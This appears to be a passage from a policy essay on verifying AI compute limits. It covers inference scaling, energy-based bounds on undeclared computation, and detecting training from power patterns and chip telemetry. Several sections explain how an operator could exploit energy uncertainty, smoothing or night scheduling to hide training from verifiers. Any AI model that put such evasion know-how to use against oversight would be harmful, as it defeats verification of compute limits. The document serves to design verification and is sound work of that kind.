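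Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds this possibility "harder to dismiss" than the worry about deployed models. The loop itself leaves no trace in public data, but the conditions for it have improved. Small models generate training data more cheaply, and models have become smaller relative to their training compute. Parameter counts fall by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that a well-known scaling rule recommends. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks has also fallen, by a median factor of 73 a year. That estimate is fragile, since averaging the same data differently and leaving out one outlying group gives 27.

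A limit on the size of training runs does little to restrict such a loop if it counts only the operations used to train the successor. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations, and a developer spends 10^25 on generating and filtering data, then trains a model on that data with 9 × 10^23. The final run complies with the limit. A law can count both amounts, but enforcing it requires finding out where the data came from, and the developer may have generated it months earlier, at another site or through another company.

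A power cap limits both the inference that generates training data and the updates that train the model on it, because the power used for either counts toward the cap. If inference can make the next model substantially better, a government that restricts only the updates is restricting the smaller part of the work. This seems to be the best reason for limiting inference at all.

### Buying capability with inference

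Inference at deployment, by contrast, does not change the model. The model may write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and select one. Ord cites estimates that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining. He gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times as much inference per task. A training-compute threshold of 10^26 would cover the second model but not the first.

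Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives DeepSeek-R1 as a real example. It took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, well under the European Union's threshold of 10^25, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The comparison does not isolate the effect of inference at deployment, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing went into o1, and R1 owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning.

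Ruiloba Portilla tried to measure that effect. He combined published benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute, sorted the models into bands, and looked at how scores rose with the number of tokens used. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10^24 operations could match those trained with 10^25, but needed many more tokens. He estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), although the two token counts he quotes, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by only a factor of 14. On a test with long documents, the factor was about 10.

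Ord and Ruiloba Portilla differ over how far inference can replace training, but not over the rate of exchange. Ord's example implies that replacing a factor of 10 in training takes about 22 times as much inference. An earlier version of his argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), uses a rule of thumb that implies 27. To replace a factor of 1,000 in training, a developer would have to make the trade three times over and use roughly 16,000 times as much inference. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the gains shrink as the number of tokens grows and then stop, and models with more training score higher at every level of inference. Ord accepts that such plateaus exist but expects companies to move them to higher levels of inference. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

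Ruiloba Portilla's results partly support that expectation. On most of the tests, models became able to use more tokens over time before their scores stopped rising. His data leave out repeated sampling, in which a system tries a problem many times and keeps the best result, and they come mostly from science and mathematics tests with few models in each band. A comparison of two OpenAI models from the same release suggests the opposite. The larger model had nine times as much training, and on a difficult scientific programming test it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On a test of tool use, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one. If this pattern is general, then on the hardest tasks, which include many of the dangerous ones, inference is a poor substitute for training.

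Whether the trade makes sense also depends on how much someone wants to use the model. Suppose a large model takes T operations to train and I operations to run over its lifetime. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, a smaller model of equal performance takes T/10 to train and 25 × I to run. The two cost the same in total when

T + I = T/10 + 25 × I

or when I is about 4 percent of T. Tokens overstate the cost somewhat, because a smaller model uses fewer operations for each one. If it has about a third as many parameters, the factor of 25 falls to about 8 and the break-even point rises to 13 percent. A company with a popular service is far above either figure. If serving the large model took as much computing as training it, the smaller model would need between four and thirteen times as much computing in total. Someone with a handful of important problems is far below the break-even point and could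 save a great deal by training less.

A training limit would therefore still burden a company that sells AI to the public, even if inference can substitute for training. Someone with only a few problems to solve is harder to stop, and a power cap would help little. At Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for an ordinary message, an answer that uses 10,000 times as much inference would take about 6 kWh. A 100 MW site could produce 400,000 such answers a day, compared with 4 billion ordinary ones. Even under the 58 kW cap that rules out a training run of 10^24 operations, the site could produce one of these answers about every six minutes.

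A cap on inference thus limits how many amplified answers an operator can produce, but hardly affects whether it can produce one. Ord worries that inference scaling could help someone who needs information about chemical or biological weapons, for whom a few good answers may be enough. No tolerable power cap would stop them from getting those answers. A cap is much more useful against the danger of a large number of AI systems working at once, for example on AI research. Ord calculates that when each copy of a model needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

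Agents, which carry out long tasks through many calls to a model, fall in between. Caparelli Piochi points out that a single task can involve hundreds of calls, and that a deployed agent's inference can add up to far more than its training. He describes a hacking agent built on a model that passes its safety tests at an ordinary inference budget. With a web search tool, a place to run code and many more attempts, the same model might find weaknesses that the tests did not anticipate. He proposes that companies declare the largest inference budget they allow for each call and test their models for dangerous abilities at that budget, but he does not propose a cap on total inference.

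These results give only modest support for limiting deployed inference as a whole. If Ord is right about how far companies can push the plateaus, a limit on training alone leaves a growing gap, and a power cap has the advantage of also covering inference. But he doesn't conclude that governments should give up thresholds, since the most capable systems will probably still combine heavy training with heavy inference. If Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus hold, the training limit provides most of the restraint on capabilities, and a cap on inference mainly burdens users. In that case, Caparelli Piochi's declarations and tests look like the better remedy, though they depend much more on the operator's honesty than a power cap does.

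A further difficulty, according to Forethought's version of the essay, is that training-compute thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If the inference behind an answer also counts, the same model can be above the threshold for one request and below it for another.

### Whether an answer counts as training

Part of this problem would remain even if inspectors could see everything that happens on a chip. For example, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model on the model's conversations with customers. The model suggests a change to a program, and the customer keeps the change or complains. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these conversations, converts the reactions into scores, updates the model's parameters, checks the new version for regressions and deploys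 it. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

The gains from this were small. In one comparison, the model's edits stayed in customers' programs 2.3 percent more often, and customers sent dissatisfied replies 3.1 percent less often. The method also removes the difference between generating rollouts and serving customers. Cursor trained the next version on the same tokens it had generated to help customers, so it did not need to generate a second set.

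Even if an inspector had a perfect record of one of the chips that wrote those answers, with every operation, every prompt and the exact version of the model, the inspector could not tell from it which of the work was training. All of it would be inference by the usual technical definition, because the parameters were fixed. Some of it was also training if judged by its purpose, but which part depended on what Cursor did with the answers hours later. The chip would have performed the same operations if the company had discarded the answers or a fault had deleted them.

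Sometimes even the operator does not know whether its inference is being used for training. Fireworks AI presumably knew that it was generating rollouts for Cursor, because it kept receiving new parameters. A provider that only sells answers gets no such sign. Its customer may just read the answers, or may save them and train a smaller model on them. Caparelli Piochi notes that this can pass on much of the larger model's ability without any extra inference at deployment. A company might also keep old conversations for years before it finds a use for them.

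A law can define which inference counts as training, for instance by including every rollout from the moment a developer plans to learn from it. The category then depends on the developer's plans and on what later happens to the data, neither of which is a property of the computation. To apply this definition, inspectors would have to track the outputs through storage, sale and filtering, and might have to wait until someone trained a model on them before they could classify the computation.

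## What total energy use reveals about the amount of computation

Counting the operations a site performed seems easier than classifying them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation, calls this compute accounting and distinguishes it from identifying the kind of work. The count is useful even when nobody knows what the work was, because no training run at the site can be larger than the total. For example, a site that performed 10^25 operations in a year did not train a model that required 10^26 operations in that year.

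*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a verifier would use a count of total operations. The verifier checks the workloads the operator declares, adds up their operations and compares the sum with what the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, there was no room for a secret training run. Baker and colleagues outlined in 2025 how to estimate the total from an electricity meter by multiplying the power at each moment by the number of operations the chips perform per joule and adding up the results. They also warned that there is "no simple way" to deduce a chip's rate of computation, because utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. Kimpson and colleagues have since calculated how large the uncertainty is when an operator tries to exploit it.

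### One reading, many amounts of work

The equation P = r × F + P₀ has three unknowns on the right: the energy per operation r, the rate of operations F and the overhead P₀. A meter measures only the total power P. Suppose a chip draws 300 W, of which 100 W is overhead. The other 200 W could come from 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) each, or from 200 trillion at 1 pJ each. A more accurate meter would not help, because the chip draws 300 W in both cases.

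The verifier could still do the division if r were a fixed property of the chip. But r depends on what the chip is doing:

r ≈ κ × α × C × V²

Here κ depends on the number format, α is the share of transistors that switch for the given data, C reflects how far the data must travel, and V is the supply voltage. The formula omits clock speed because, at a fixed voltage, a faster clock means more operations per second but the same energy for each. Clock speed still affects energy indirectly, since a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage.

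Kimpson and colleagues measured three of the four factors on an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip from 2020. They ran the same matrix multiplication with every combination of five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements.

| Factor | What varied | Highest energy per operation relative to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 times |
| Data values | All zeros to constantly changing bits | 1.88 times |
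| Data movement | On-chip cache or main memory | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | About 10 percent either way | About 1.5 times (assumed, not measured) |

Over all the combinations, energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ, a factor of about 25.

Number format also affects power draw on newer hardware. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that a Blackwell chip drew up to 46 W in tests with 8-bit numbers and under 17 W with 4-bit ones.

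A chip's power draw depends on the data values it processes, because a transistor uses most of its energy when it switches. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100. When every entry in a matrix was the same number, the chip drew about 239 W. With random entries, it drew 398 W, or 67 percent more, and performed 4 percent fewer operations per second. A verifier who inferred more computation from the higher reading would have been wrong. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, found that data values changed power draw by up to 100 W on the later H100 and H200.

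Data movement has an effect of only 4 percent because large matrix multiplications use each number many times once the chip has fetched it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) puts a 16-bit operation on an H100 at 0.52 pJ and the transfer of one bit from main memory at 11.68 pJ, so fetching a 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 360 operations. Inference involves many such fetches, but a chip that serves many users at once can share each fetch among them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the energy per token on one H100 fell by a factor of 43 to 47 when the chip handled 64 requests at once instead of one. Each token takes roughly the same arithmetic either way, so the same amount of energy could correspond to very different amounts of inference.

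The operator also partly controls voltage and clock speed. As with Meta's GB200s, the last few hundred watts add little speed. In tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, a chip limited to 700 W used 40 percent more power than one limited to 500 W but did only about 21 percent more work on a demanding multiplication. Software can unintentionally have a similar effect. In *Chopper* (2025), a study of inefficiency in training, a newer version of a standard training library let the chips run at clock speeds 20 to 25 percent higher while drawing almost the same power.

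### The largest computation a reading cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues express the uncertainty as a single number, β (beta). It is the largest amount of undeclared computation that an energy reading cannot rule out, divided by the most computation the machine could do in the same period using the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the machine could do undeclared work equal to up to half its capacity without producing a suspicious reading.

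The calculation assumes that the verifier trusts the meter and has confirmed by other means that the declared work really ran in the declared format. The energy over the period then has three parts:

E = r_d × C_d + r_u × C_u + E₀

C_d and C_u are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations, r_d and r_u are their average energies per operation, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier knows C_d and the total energy use E. It knows only that r_d lies between r_low and r_high, and that E₀ lies within a range of width ΔE₀.

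A reading is suspicious only if it is higher than the declared work could explain, which means higher than r_high × C_d plus the largest possible overhead. The most undeclared work can escape notice if the declared work and the overhead in fact took as little energy as possible, and if each undeclared operation took only the minimum, r_min. That gives

C_u ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × C_d + ΔE₀) / r_min

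Dividing by the machine's capacity turns this into a limit on β. If h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up, the energy limit is

s × h + b, where s = (r_high − r_low) / r_min and b = ΔP₀ / (r_min × F_max)

F_max is the machine's peak rate in the declared format, and ΔP₀ is the uncertainty about overhead in watts. The energy limit rises with h because every declared operation adds uncertainty about the energy used by the declared work.

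Undeclared work also needs time on the chip, and the declared work leaves at most a share 1 − h of it. The capacity limit is

γ × (1 − h)

where γ is the peak speed of the undeclared work's number format divided by that of the declared format. An A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second but only 312 trillion 16-bit ones, so γ is 2 if the declared work is 16-bit and the undeclared work is 8-bit. This is why β can exceed 1.

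β is the smaller of the two limits. With little declared work there is plenty of time but not much unexplained energy, and when the declared work fills the machine there is no time left. The uncertainty is therefore greatest at some point in between, where the two limits are equal:

h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ) and β* = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ)

### Measurements on the A100

The declared work, done in 16-bit arithmetic, used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, depending on the data and where the chip fetched it from. To estimate the minimum energy per operation of undeclared work, Kimpson and colleagues added different amounts of 8-bit multiplication to a fixed 10-second test and measured how much the total energy rose. It rose by 0.53 pJ per added operation. They use the lower confidence limit, 0.51 pJ, as r_min.

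The overhead estimate comes from 25 readings of the chip's power draw in five idle states, ranging from before it had loaded any software to just after it had finished heavy work. The readings ran from 62.9 to 96.2 W. Allowing for 5 percent meter error in each direction widens the range to 41.2 W.

The two terms of the energy limit are then

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26

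With γ = 2, the peak lies at h* = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 0.42 and has height β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16.

| Declared use of the machine | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

At 42 percent declared use, the chip performs 131 trillion declared operations per second. The verifier's uncertainty about the energy these operations use is 143 W, and the overhead adds 41 W. The verifier therefore cannot account for 184 W on a chip rated at 400 W. That is enough power for 361 trillion operations per second at 0.51 pJ each, or 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit speed.

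### How much the bound overstates

The 1.16 bound is a worst case in which the declared work, the overhead and the undeclared work all use the least possible energy at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues don't show that a chip can do this. They also assume that undeclared work runs at the chip's published peak speed, which real programs do not reach. With the speeds they measured, the bound falls to 0.91.

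Pairs of tests on a second A100 measured how much of the uncertainty is real. Both tests in a pair performed the same declared work and used nearly the same energy, but one also performed undeclared work. The largest amount of undeclared work that passed the verifier's test was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, with declared work at 21.6 percent. The formula gives 0.72 at that level of use. The true worst case for a verifier with a meter and a confirmed number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is large for a method meant to show that a declaration omits nothing important.

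The minimum of 0.51 pJ is also generous to the operator, since it comes from multiplying zeros. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured a block of the language model Pythia-6.9B, with its parameters converted to 8 bits, as it processed ordinary text. It used at least 2.53 pJ per operation in one configuration and 3.16 pJ in another. Replacing only 0.51 with 2.53 in the formula lowers β from 1.16 to about 0.40, so much of the original 1.16 comes from operations that are useless for training. But the two configurations don't establish a minimum for all useful work, and a more efficient program might need less energy.

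### What further access would achieve

The verifier can narrow the range by learning more about the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues add one kind of knowledge at a time and recalculate the worst case.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The energy reading and the declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| Also how much energy the declared work takes, from running it again on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 |
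| Also that any undeclared work costs at least as much as the measured language-model blocks | 0.071 |
| Also that the overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work gives the largest absolute improvement. The verifier then has the actual data and can measure the energy directly, so the range of 1.09 pJ shrinks to the difference between its chips and the operator's, which the calculation assumes is 0.05 pJ. That assumption is reasonable for chips of the same model, since three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2 or 3 percent. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, as it might be between chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54.

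For this step, the verifier must know the clock speed and voltage of the operator's chips, because otherwise the energy it measures on its own chips may not apply. No verifier can know these settings today, and without them β stays near 1 and running the work again achieves almost nothing. Operators could lock their clocks under an agreement, chips could report their settings in an unforgeable form, or an antenna next to the rack might pick up the clock frequency, but none of these methods is ready for use.

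The last two steps also give the verifier no new access. They are assumptions about what an operator would want to do and about the state of the chip, and they lower β from 0.34 to 0.059. A trusted sensor for the overhead would give the verifier new access and lower β further, to 0.030. Energy accounting would then be quite precise, but the verifier would by that point have the operator's workloads and data, a cluster on which to repeat them, and sensors inside the building, so the electricity meter would be a small part of the system.

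Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who knows that any undeclared work would be 16-bit, which lowers the first figure from 1.16 to 0.66. They argue that someone secretly training a frontier model would very probably use 16-bit arithmetic. This is plausible for the A100, whose 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers. The assumption is less safe for newer chips, since DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in an 8-bit format that those chips support. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that moving much of a model's arithmetic to 8 bits raised training speed by about 21 percent on Nvidia's B300.

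### From one chip to a data center

All of these energy figures come from one model of GPU, and most from a single card. Kimpson and colleagues could not set the chip's clock speed, so the range for declared work may be too narrow. They also read energy use from a counter on the chip. A verifier would instead use an external meter, which has its own errors and includes the power used for cooling and electrical conversion.

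Newer chips have to be measured separately. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) ran the same image-recognition models on two recent Nvidia chips, the B200 and B300. On one model, the B200 processed 8.8 images per joule and the B300 only 2.9. On another, the B300 processed 5.68 and the B200 5.11. At a site with both chips, the verifier would have to know which chip did which work to convert joules into operations.

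The accuracy of an energy estimate also depends on where the meters are. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but the verifier must subtract the energy used by processors, network equipment and cooling, and each subtraction adds error. Metering every chip separately would avoid this but might require changing the design of thousands of servers. At Meta's 150 MW site, Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in the racks consistently reported too much power, and engineers had to correct the readings with sensors further up the line. Cooling used more power in summer, and for short periods it used more than the engineers had planned for.

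The uncertainty about energy per operation does not average out over thousands of chips, as random errors might, because an operator can choose the number formats, data and clock speeds for every chip at once. Kimpson and colleagues leave the bound for a whole facility as an open problem, since the operator also decides how to spread the declared work among the chips.

A rough calculation still gives a sense of scale. The 100 MW site from the earlier examples can perform at most about 9 × 10^19 16-bit operations per second. If the A100 shares applied there, which nobody has tested, the computation that a reading could not rule out would reach 10^26 operations in the following times.

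| β | Time to 10^26 undeclared operations at 100 MW |
|---|---|
| 1.16 (worst case with meter and known format) | 11 days |
| 0.41 (demonstrated) | 31 days |
| 0.059 (all further knowledge and assumptions) | 217 days |

Even in the last case, the uncertainty would reach 10^24 operations, the limit in one proposed treaty, in just over two days. Energy accounting might eventually help enforce a threshold of 10^26 operations at a site of this size, but it seems too imprecise to enforce one of 10^24.

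Even a perfect count of operations would not be enough to check an operator's declaration, because chips often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing intermediate results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run with 10^25 declared operations for which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The meter records the energy used for both the original and repeated operations. If the law counts only the original ones, the verifier must also establish how much of the work was repetition, or an honest operator will appear to have hidden a third of its computing.

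### Below the cap

A power cap still limits computation, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. At that speed, the 100 MW site would need more than six days to perform 10^26 8-bit operations. A verifier who knows which chips are installed can therefore rule out a run of that size in six days or less without measuring energy.

A power reading below the cap adds little information about the amount of computation. An A100 drawing 200 W, half its rated power, could be performing 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second if overhead is lowest and the operations use the least energy. That is 88 percent of its full 16-bit speed. With the most energy-intensive 32-bit operations, it could be performing only about 10 trillion per second. An operator that uses 50 MW under a 100 MW cap has therefore not shown that it did half as much computing as the cap allows.

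Multiplying the hours each chip was active by a realistic maximum speed may give a better upper limit on computation than energy use does. Baker and colleagues list this as an alternative to estimating operations from energy. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and ordinary meters on the power supply to each server could confirm which machines were running. However, the method can make honest operators look suspicious, because it counts a chip that spends most of an hour waiting for memory as though it had worked efficiently throughout. This would especially affect inference with few simultaneous users.

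Baker and colleagues also point out that a power measurement may yield only a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was running inference. The verifier would then need to know the kind of work before calculating the amount. It cannot determine the kind of work from total energy use, although Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tries to do so from fast recordings of a chip's current.

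## What the pattern of power use reveals about the kind of work

A site's power use rises and falls from second to second, and training may produce a different pattern from inference. If a verifier could recognize training from that pattern, a government could restrict training without restricting the power used to serve users. Four studies from 2026 test how well a verifier could do this. Three use measurements on real chips, and the only one that covers a whole site is a simulation.

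### The rhythm of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips each work on their own part of a batch of data. In the forward pass the model makes its predictions, and in the backward pass the chips work out how each parameter should change to improve them. Power draw stays high during both passes. The chips then exchange and combine their results, and none of them can start the next batch until the exchange finishes. Much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle during the exchange, so power draw drops. One round of computing and communicating is called an iteration, and the regular repetition of these rounds is called the iteration cadence.

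Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model a frontier training run as completing about one iteration a second. The compute phase takes 55 to 80 percent of each iteration, and power falls by about 30 percent in the communication phase. Real runs vary a good deal around these values. Power swings in training repeat at intervals of one second to tens of seconds, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters can shed 80 to 95 percent of their load within a fraction of a second.

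A recording of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, from *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), shows the pattern clearly. Each server's power follows a square wave, and the power of all eight drops at the same time. Power also drops less often for another reason. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of fine-tuning runs (short training runs that adapt a finished model) ten times a second, and found that it fell to a low plateau whenever the run stopped to save a copy of the model.

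Synchronization makes the rhythm visible from outside the building. If the power draw of 10,000 chips rises and falls in step by 200 W each, the site's power swings by 2 MW. If the chips vary independently, most of the swings cancel, and the total fluctuates by only about 200 W × √10,000, or 20 kW.

### Why serving users is mostly irregular

A model answers a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic hardware busy and causes a short burst of high power. It then generates the answer token by token, and the chip draws less power because it is often waiting for memory.

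Most serving software uses continuous batching, which removes finished answers after each token and admits new requests in their place. Some users' prompts are therefore starting while other users' answers are halfway through. The work in each step changes with the mix of requests, so the server's power fluctuates over a wide range of frequencies. It would alternate between these two levels if the server answered a whole group of requests before taking in the next. Separate servers also don't need to run in sync with one another.

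This difference persists when many servers share a power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements from cloud data centers, in which training left only about 3 percent of power capacity free because its peaks were synchronized. Inference left about 21 percent free because its peaks rarely coincided.

Mughees and colleagues note that, over longer periods, training resembles a steady industrial load, while inference follows users' daily and weekly routines. Even a slow meter could record this difference, but it is weak evidence of which kind of work a site is doing. A company that runs bulk inference at night, when user demand is low, also has a steady load. Training at night, as DeepSeek does, would likewise flatten the load of a site that serves users by day.

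### Finding the rhythm from outside the building

Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who also calculated the β bound on undeclared computation, simulated the power use of a site where one job made up 90 percent of the AI load. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The dominant job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the other half. The verifier had to tell which it was from five minutes of readings from a single meter.

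The main difficulty is that the cadence varies. Every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A standard test for a sharp peak at one frequency detected 98 percent of the training runs when the cadence was constant, 59 percent when it varied by 0.1 Hz (a tenth of a cycle per second), and 23 percent when it varied by 0.4 Hz.

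Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that astronomers use to search for gravitational waves. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

V = (1/N) × (sum of L − λ × sum of jumps)

N is the number of frames. L is the logarithm of the strength at the path's frequency, relative to the typical strength in that frame. The jumps are the changes in frequency between neighboring frames, counted in steps of 1/16 Hz, and λ is a penalty, equal to 1 in the study. A path can therefore follow a drifting rhythm, but leaping between unrelated fluctuations lowers its score. The method reports training if V is above about 0.91, a threshold that only 1 percent of the simulations without a dominant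 training run exceed. In one example with inference alone, the best path scored 0.73.

At that false-alarm rate, the method detected every training run whose cadence varied by up to 0.4 Hz. It detected 99 percent at 0.8 Hz and 96 percent at 1.5 Hz.

### How fast the meter must be

Each reading of a power meter is an average over a short time. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies the size of a rhythm with frequency f by

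|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

For a 1 Hz rhythm and τ = 0.5 seconds, πfτ is 1.57 and its sine is 1, so the readings keep 1/1.57, or 64 percent, of the swing. With τ = 1 second, the sine is zero and the rhythm disappears from the readings, because each average covers exactly one full cycle and so contains the same mix of high and low power whenever it begins.

| Averaging time | Left of a 0.5 Hz rhythm | Left of a 1 Hz rhythm | Left of a 1.5 Hz rhythm |
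|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.25 s | 97% | 90% | 78% |
| 0.5 s | 90% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 s | 64% | 0% | 21% |
| 2 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the simulations, the method still found 94 percent of the training runs when the meter averaged over half a second, but 32 percent when it averaged over one second.

The meter must also take readings often enough, because a rhythm needs at least two readings per cycle to appear at its true frequency. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Two readings a second were enough, although rhythms above 1 Hz then appear at the wrong frequency. The method detects a 1.2 Hz rhythm at 0.8 Hz, for example. Meters that filter out fast variations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

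Enforcing a power cap requires far fewer readings than telling training from inference. If the law counts hourly averages, 24 readings a day are enough, compared with 172,800 at two readings a second. But slow readings hide the pattern that distinguishes training. A one-minute average keeps at most about 0.5 percent of a swing that repeats about once a second, so a 30 MW swing at the 100 MW site would shrink to less than 0.2 MW. A government that installs slow meters to enforce its cap therefore cannot use their records later to look for training. If the law also forbids brief peaks, the inspector needs fast readings to enforce the cap as well.

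### From the simulation to a real site

No one has yet tested this method on a real data center. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with recordings. They deliberately made the simulated inference noisy, and it fluctuates more than training does at the frequencies the method searches, so the high detection rates don't depend on inference drawing steady power.

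The frequency range may be too narrow. It covers iterations lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while some real runs have iterations of ten seconds or more. The sharp edges of a slow square wave also produce higher-frequency components that might still fall within the range, but the simulations did not include runs this slow. A verifier could search lower frequencies but would need longer frames.

A real site may also have equipment or software that evens out its power use. Ardestani and colleagues report that the smoothing software Meta uses to control power swings completely removed the pulses of training on a very large cluster. A flat reading is therefore weak evidence that a site is not training, even if the operator is not trying to hide anything. If batteries smooth the power, Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

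Finally, the method detects a large training run but does not measure its size. If the law permits small training runs, the verifier also needs to know the size, and total energy use gives only a loose upper bound on it.

### Sensors on the chip and its cables

Readings from individual chips contain more information. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of GPU, from a laptop GPU to the B200, with up to eight GPUs in a machine. They built a classifier from 400 decision trees that vote on each 30-second stretch of readings.

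The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook about 3 percent of non-training work for training. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the classifier's examples and then tested it on that model, it correctly classified over 99 percent of undisguised work. One reading per second was enough here, unlike at the facility meter, because the other counters supply information that the power readings lack.

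The classifier needed data on how the readings change over time. Rahman and Tajdari checked how many operations were performed per byte fetched from memory in 286 configurations of work other than training, mostly inference. In 101 of them, or 35 percent, the ratio was in the range typical of training.

Since the operator controls the chips, Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that future hardware will prevent false readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this assumption by clamping a current probe around the supply cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. The recordings cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI.

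The classifier first detects whether the chip is doing AI work and then whether that work is training. It was right 97 percent of the time on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55 percent for always answering "training".

A single chip has no communication phase because it has no other chips to wait for, so the classifier relies on a brief dip in power that inference lacks, rather than on the one-second cadence. The dip occurs after each backward pass, when the chip runs the optimizer update to change the parameters. Power falls because this step moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic.

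The probe could be somewhat slower, since accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 readings a second, but that rate is 19,000 times the minimum for the facility meter. A verifier would also need one probe per chip, or about 69,000 for a 100 MW site full of H100s, unless it checked only a sample. Gargiulo and Kulp worked with one chip. They expect the same signs to appear on others but have not shown this.

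### Checking the work against a declaration

In the November study, Kimpson tries to avoid having to recognize training. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the current while the chip does it. The verifier then watches for current that looks different from that recording. This method requires no examples of training or of the ways an operator might disguise it.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was processing prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. An algorithm learned what five-second stretches of this work look like and scored later stretches by how unusual they were. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches were unusual.

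On the test day, the chip ran 192 short episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, during declared inference. The recording cut off four of them, and the monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an earlier alarm was still active when the episode began, and Kimpson counted these as detected.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Less than half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idling, so the data are compatible with up to six false alarms an hour while a chip serves users. Even at the observed rate, a verifier monitoring 69,000 chips separately would get almost 190,000 false alarms a day.

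The method also depends heavily on the first recordings. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of them, the monitor flagged all prompt processing as suspicious. When the recordings came from four minutes of a single day, it flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Worse, faulty recordings can make the monitor miss training without any sign of a fault, so the verifier has to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training. A real service that offers many models under varying load would have far more to record.

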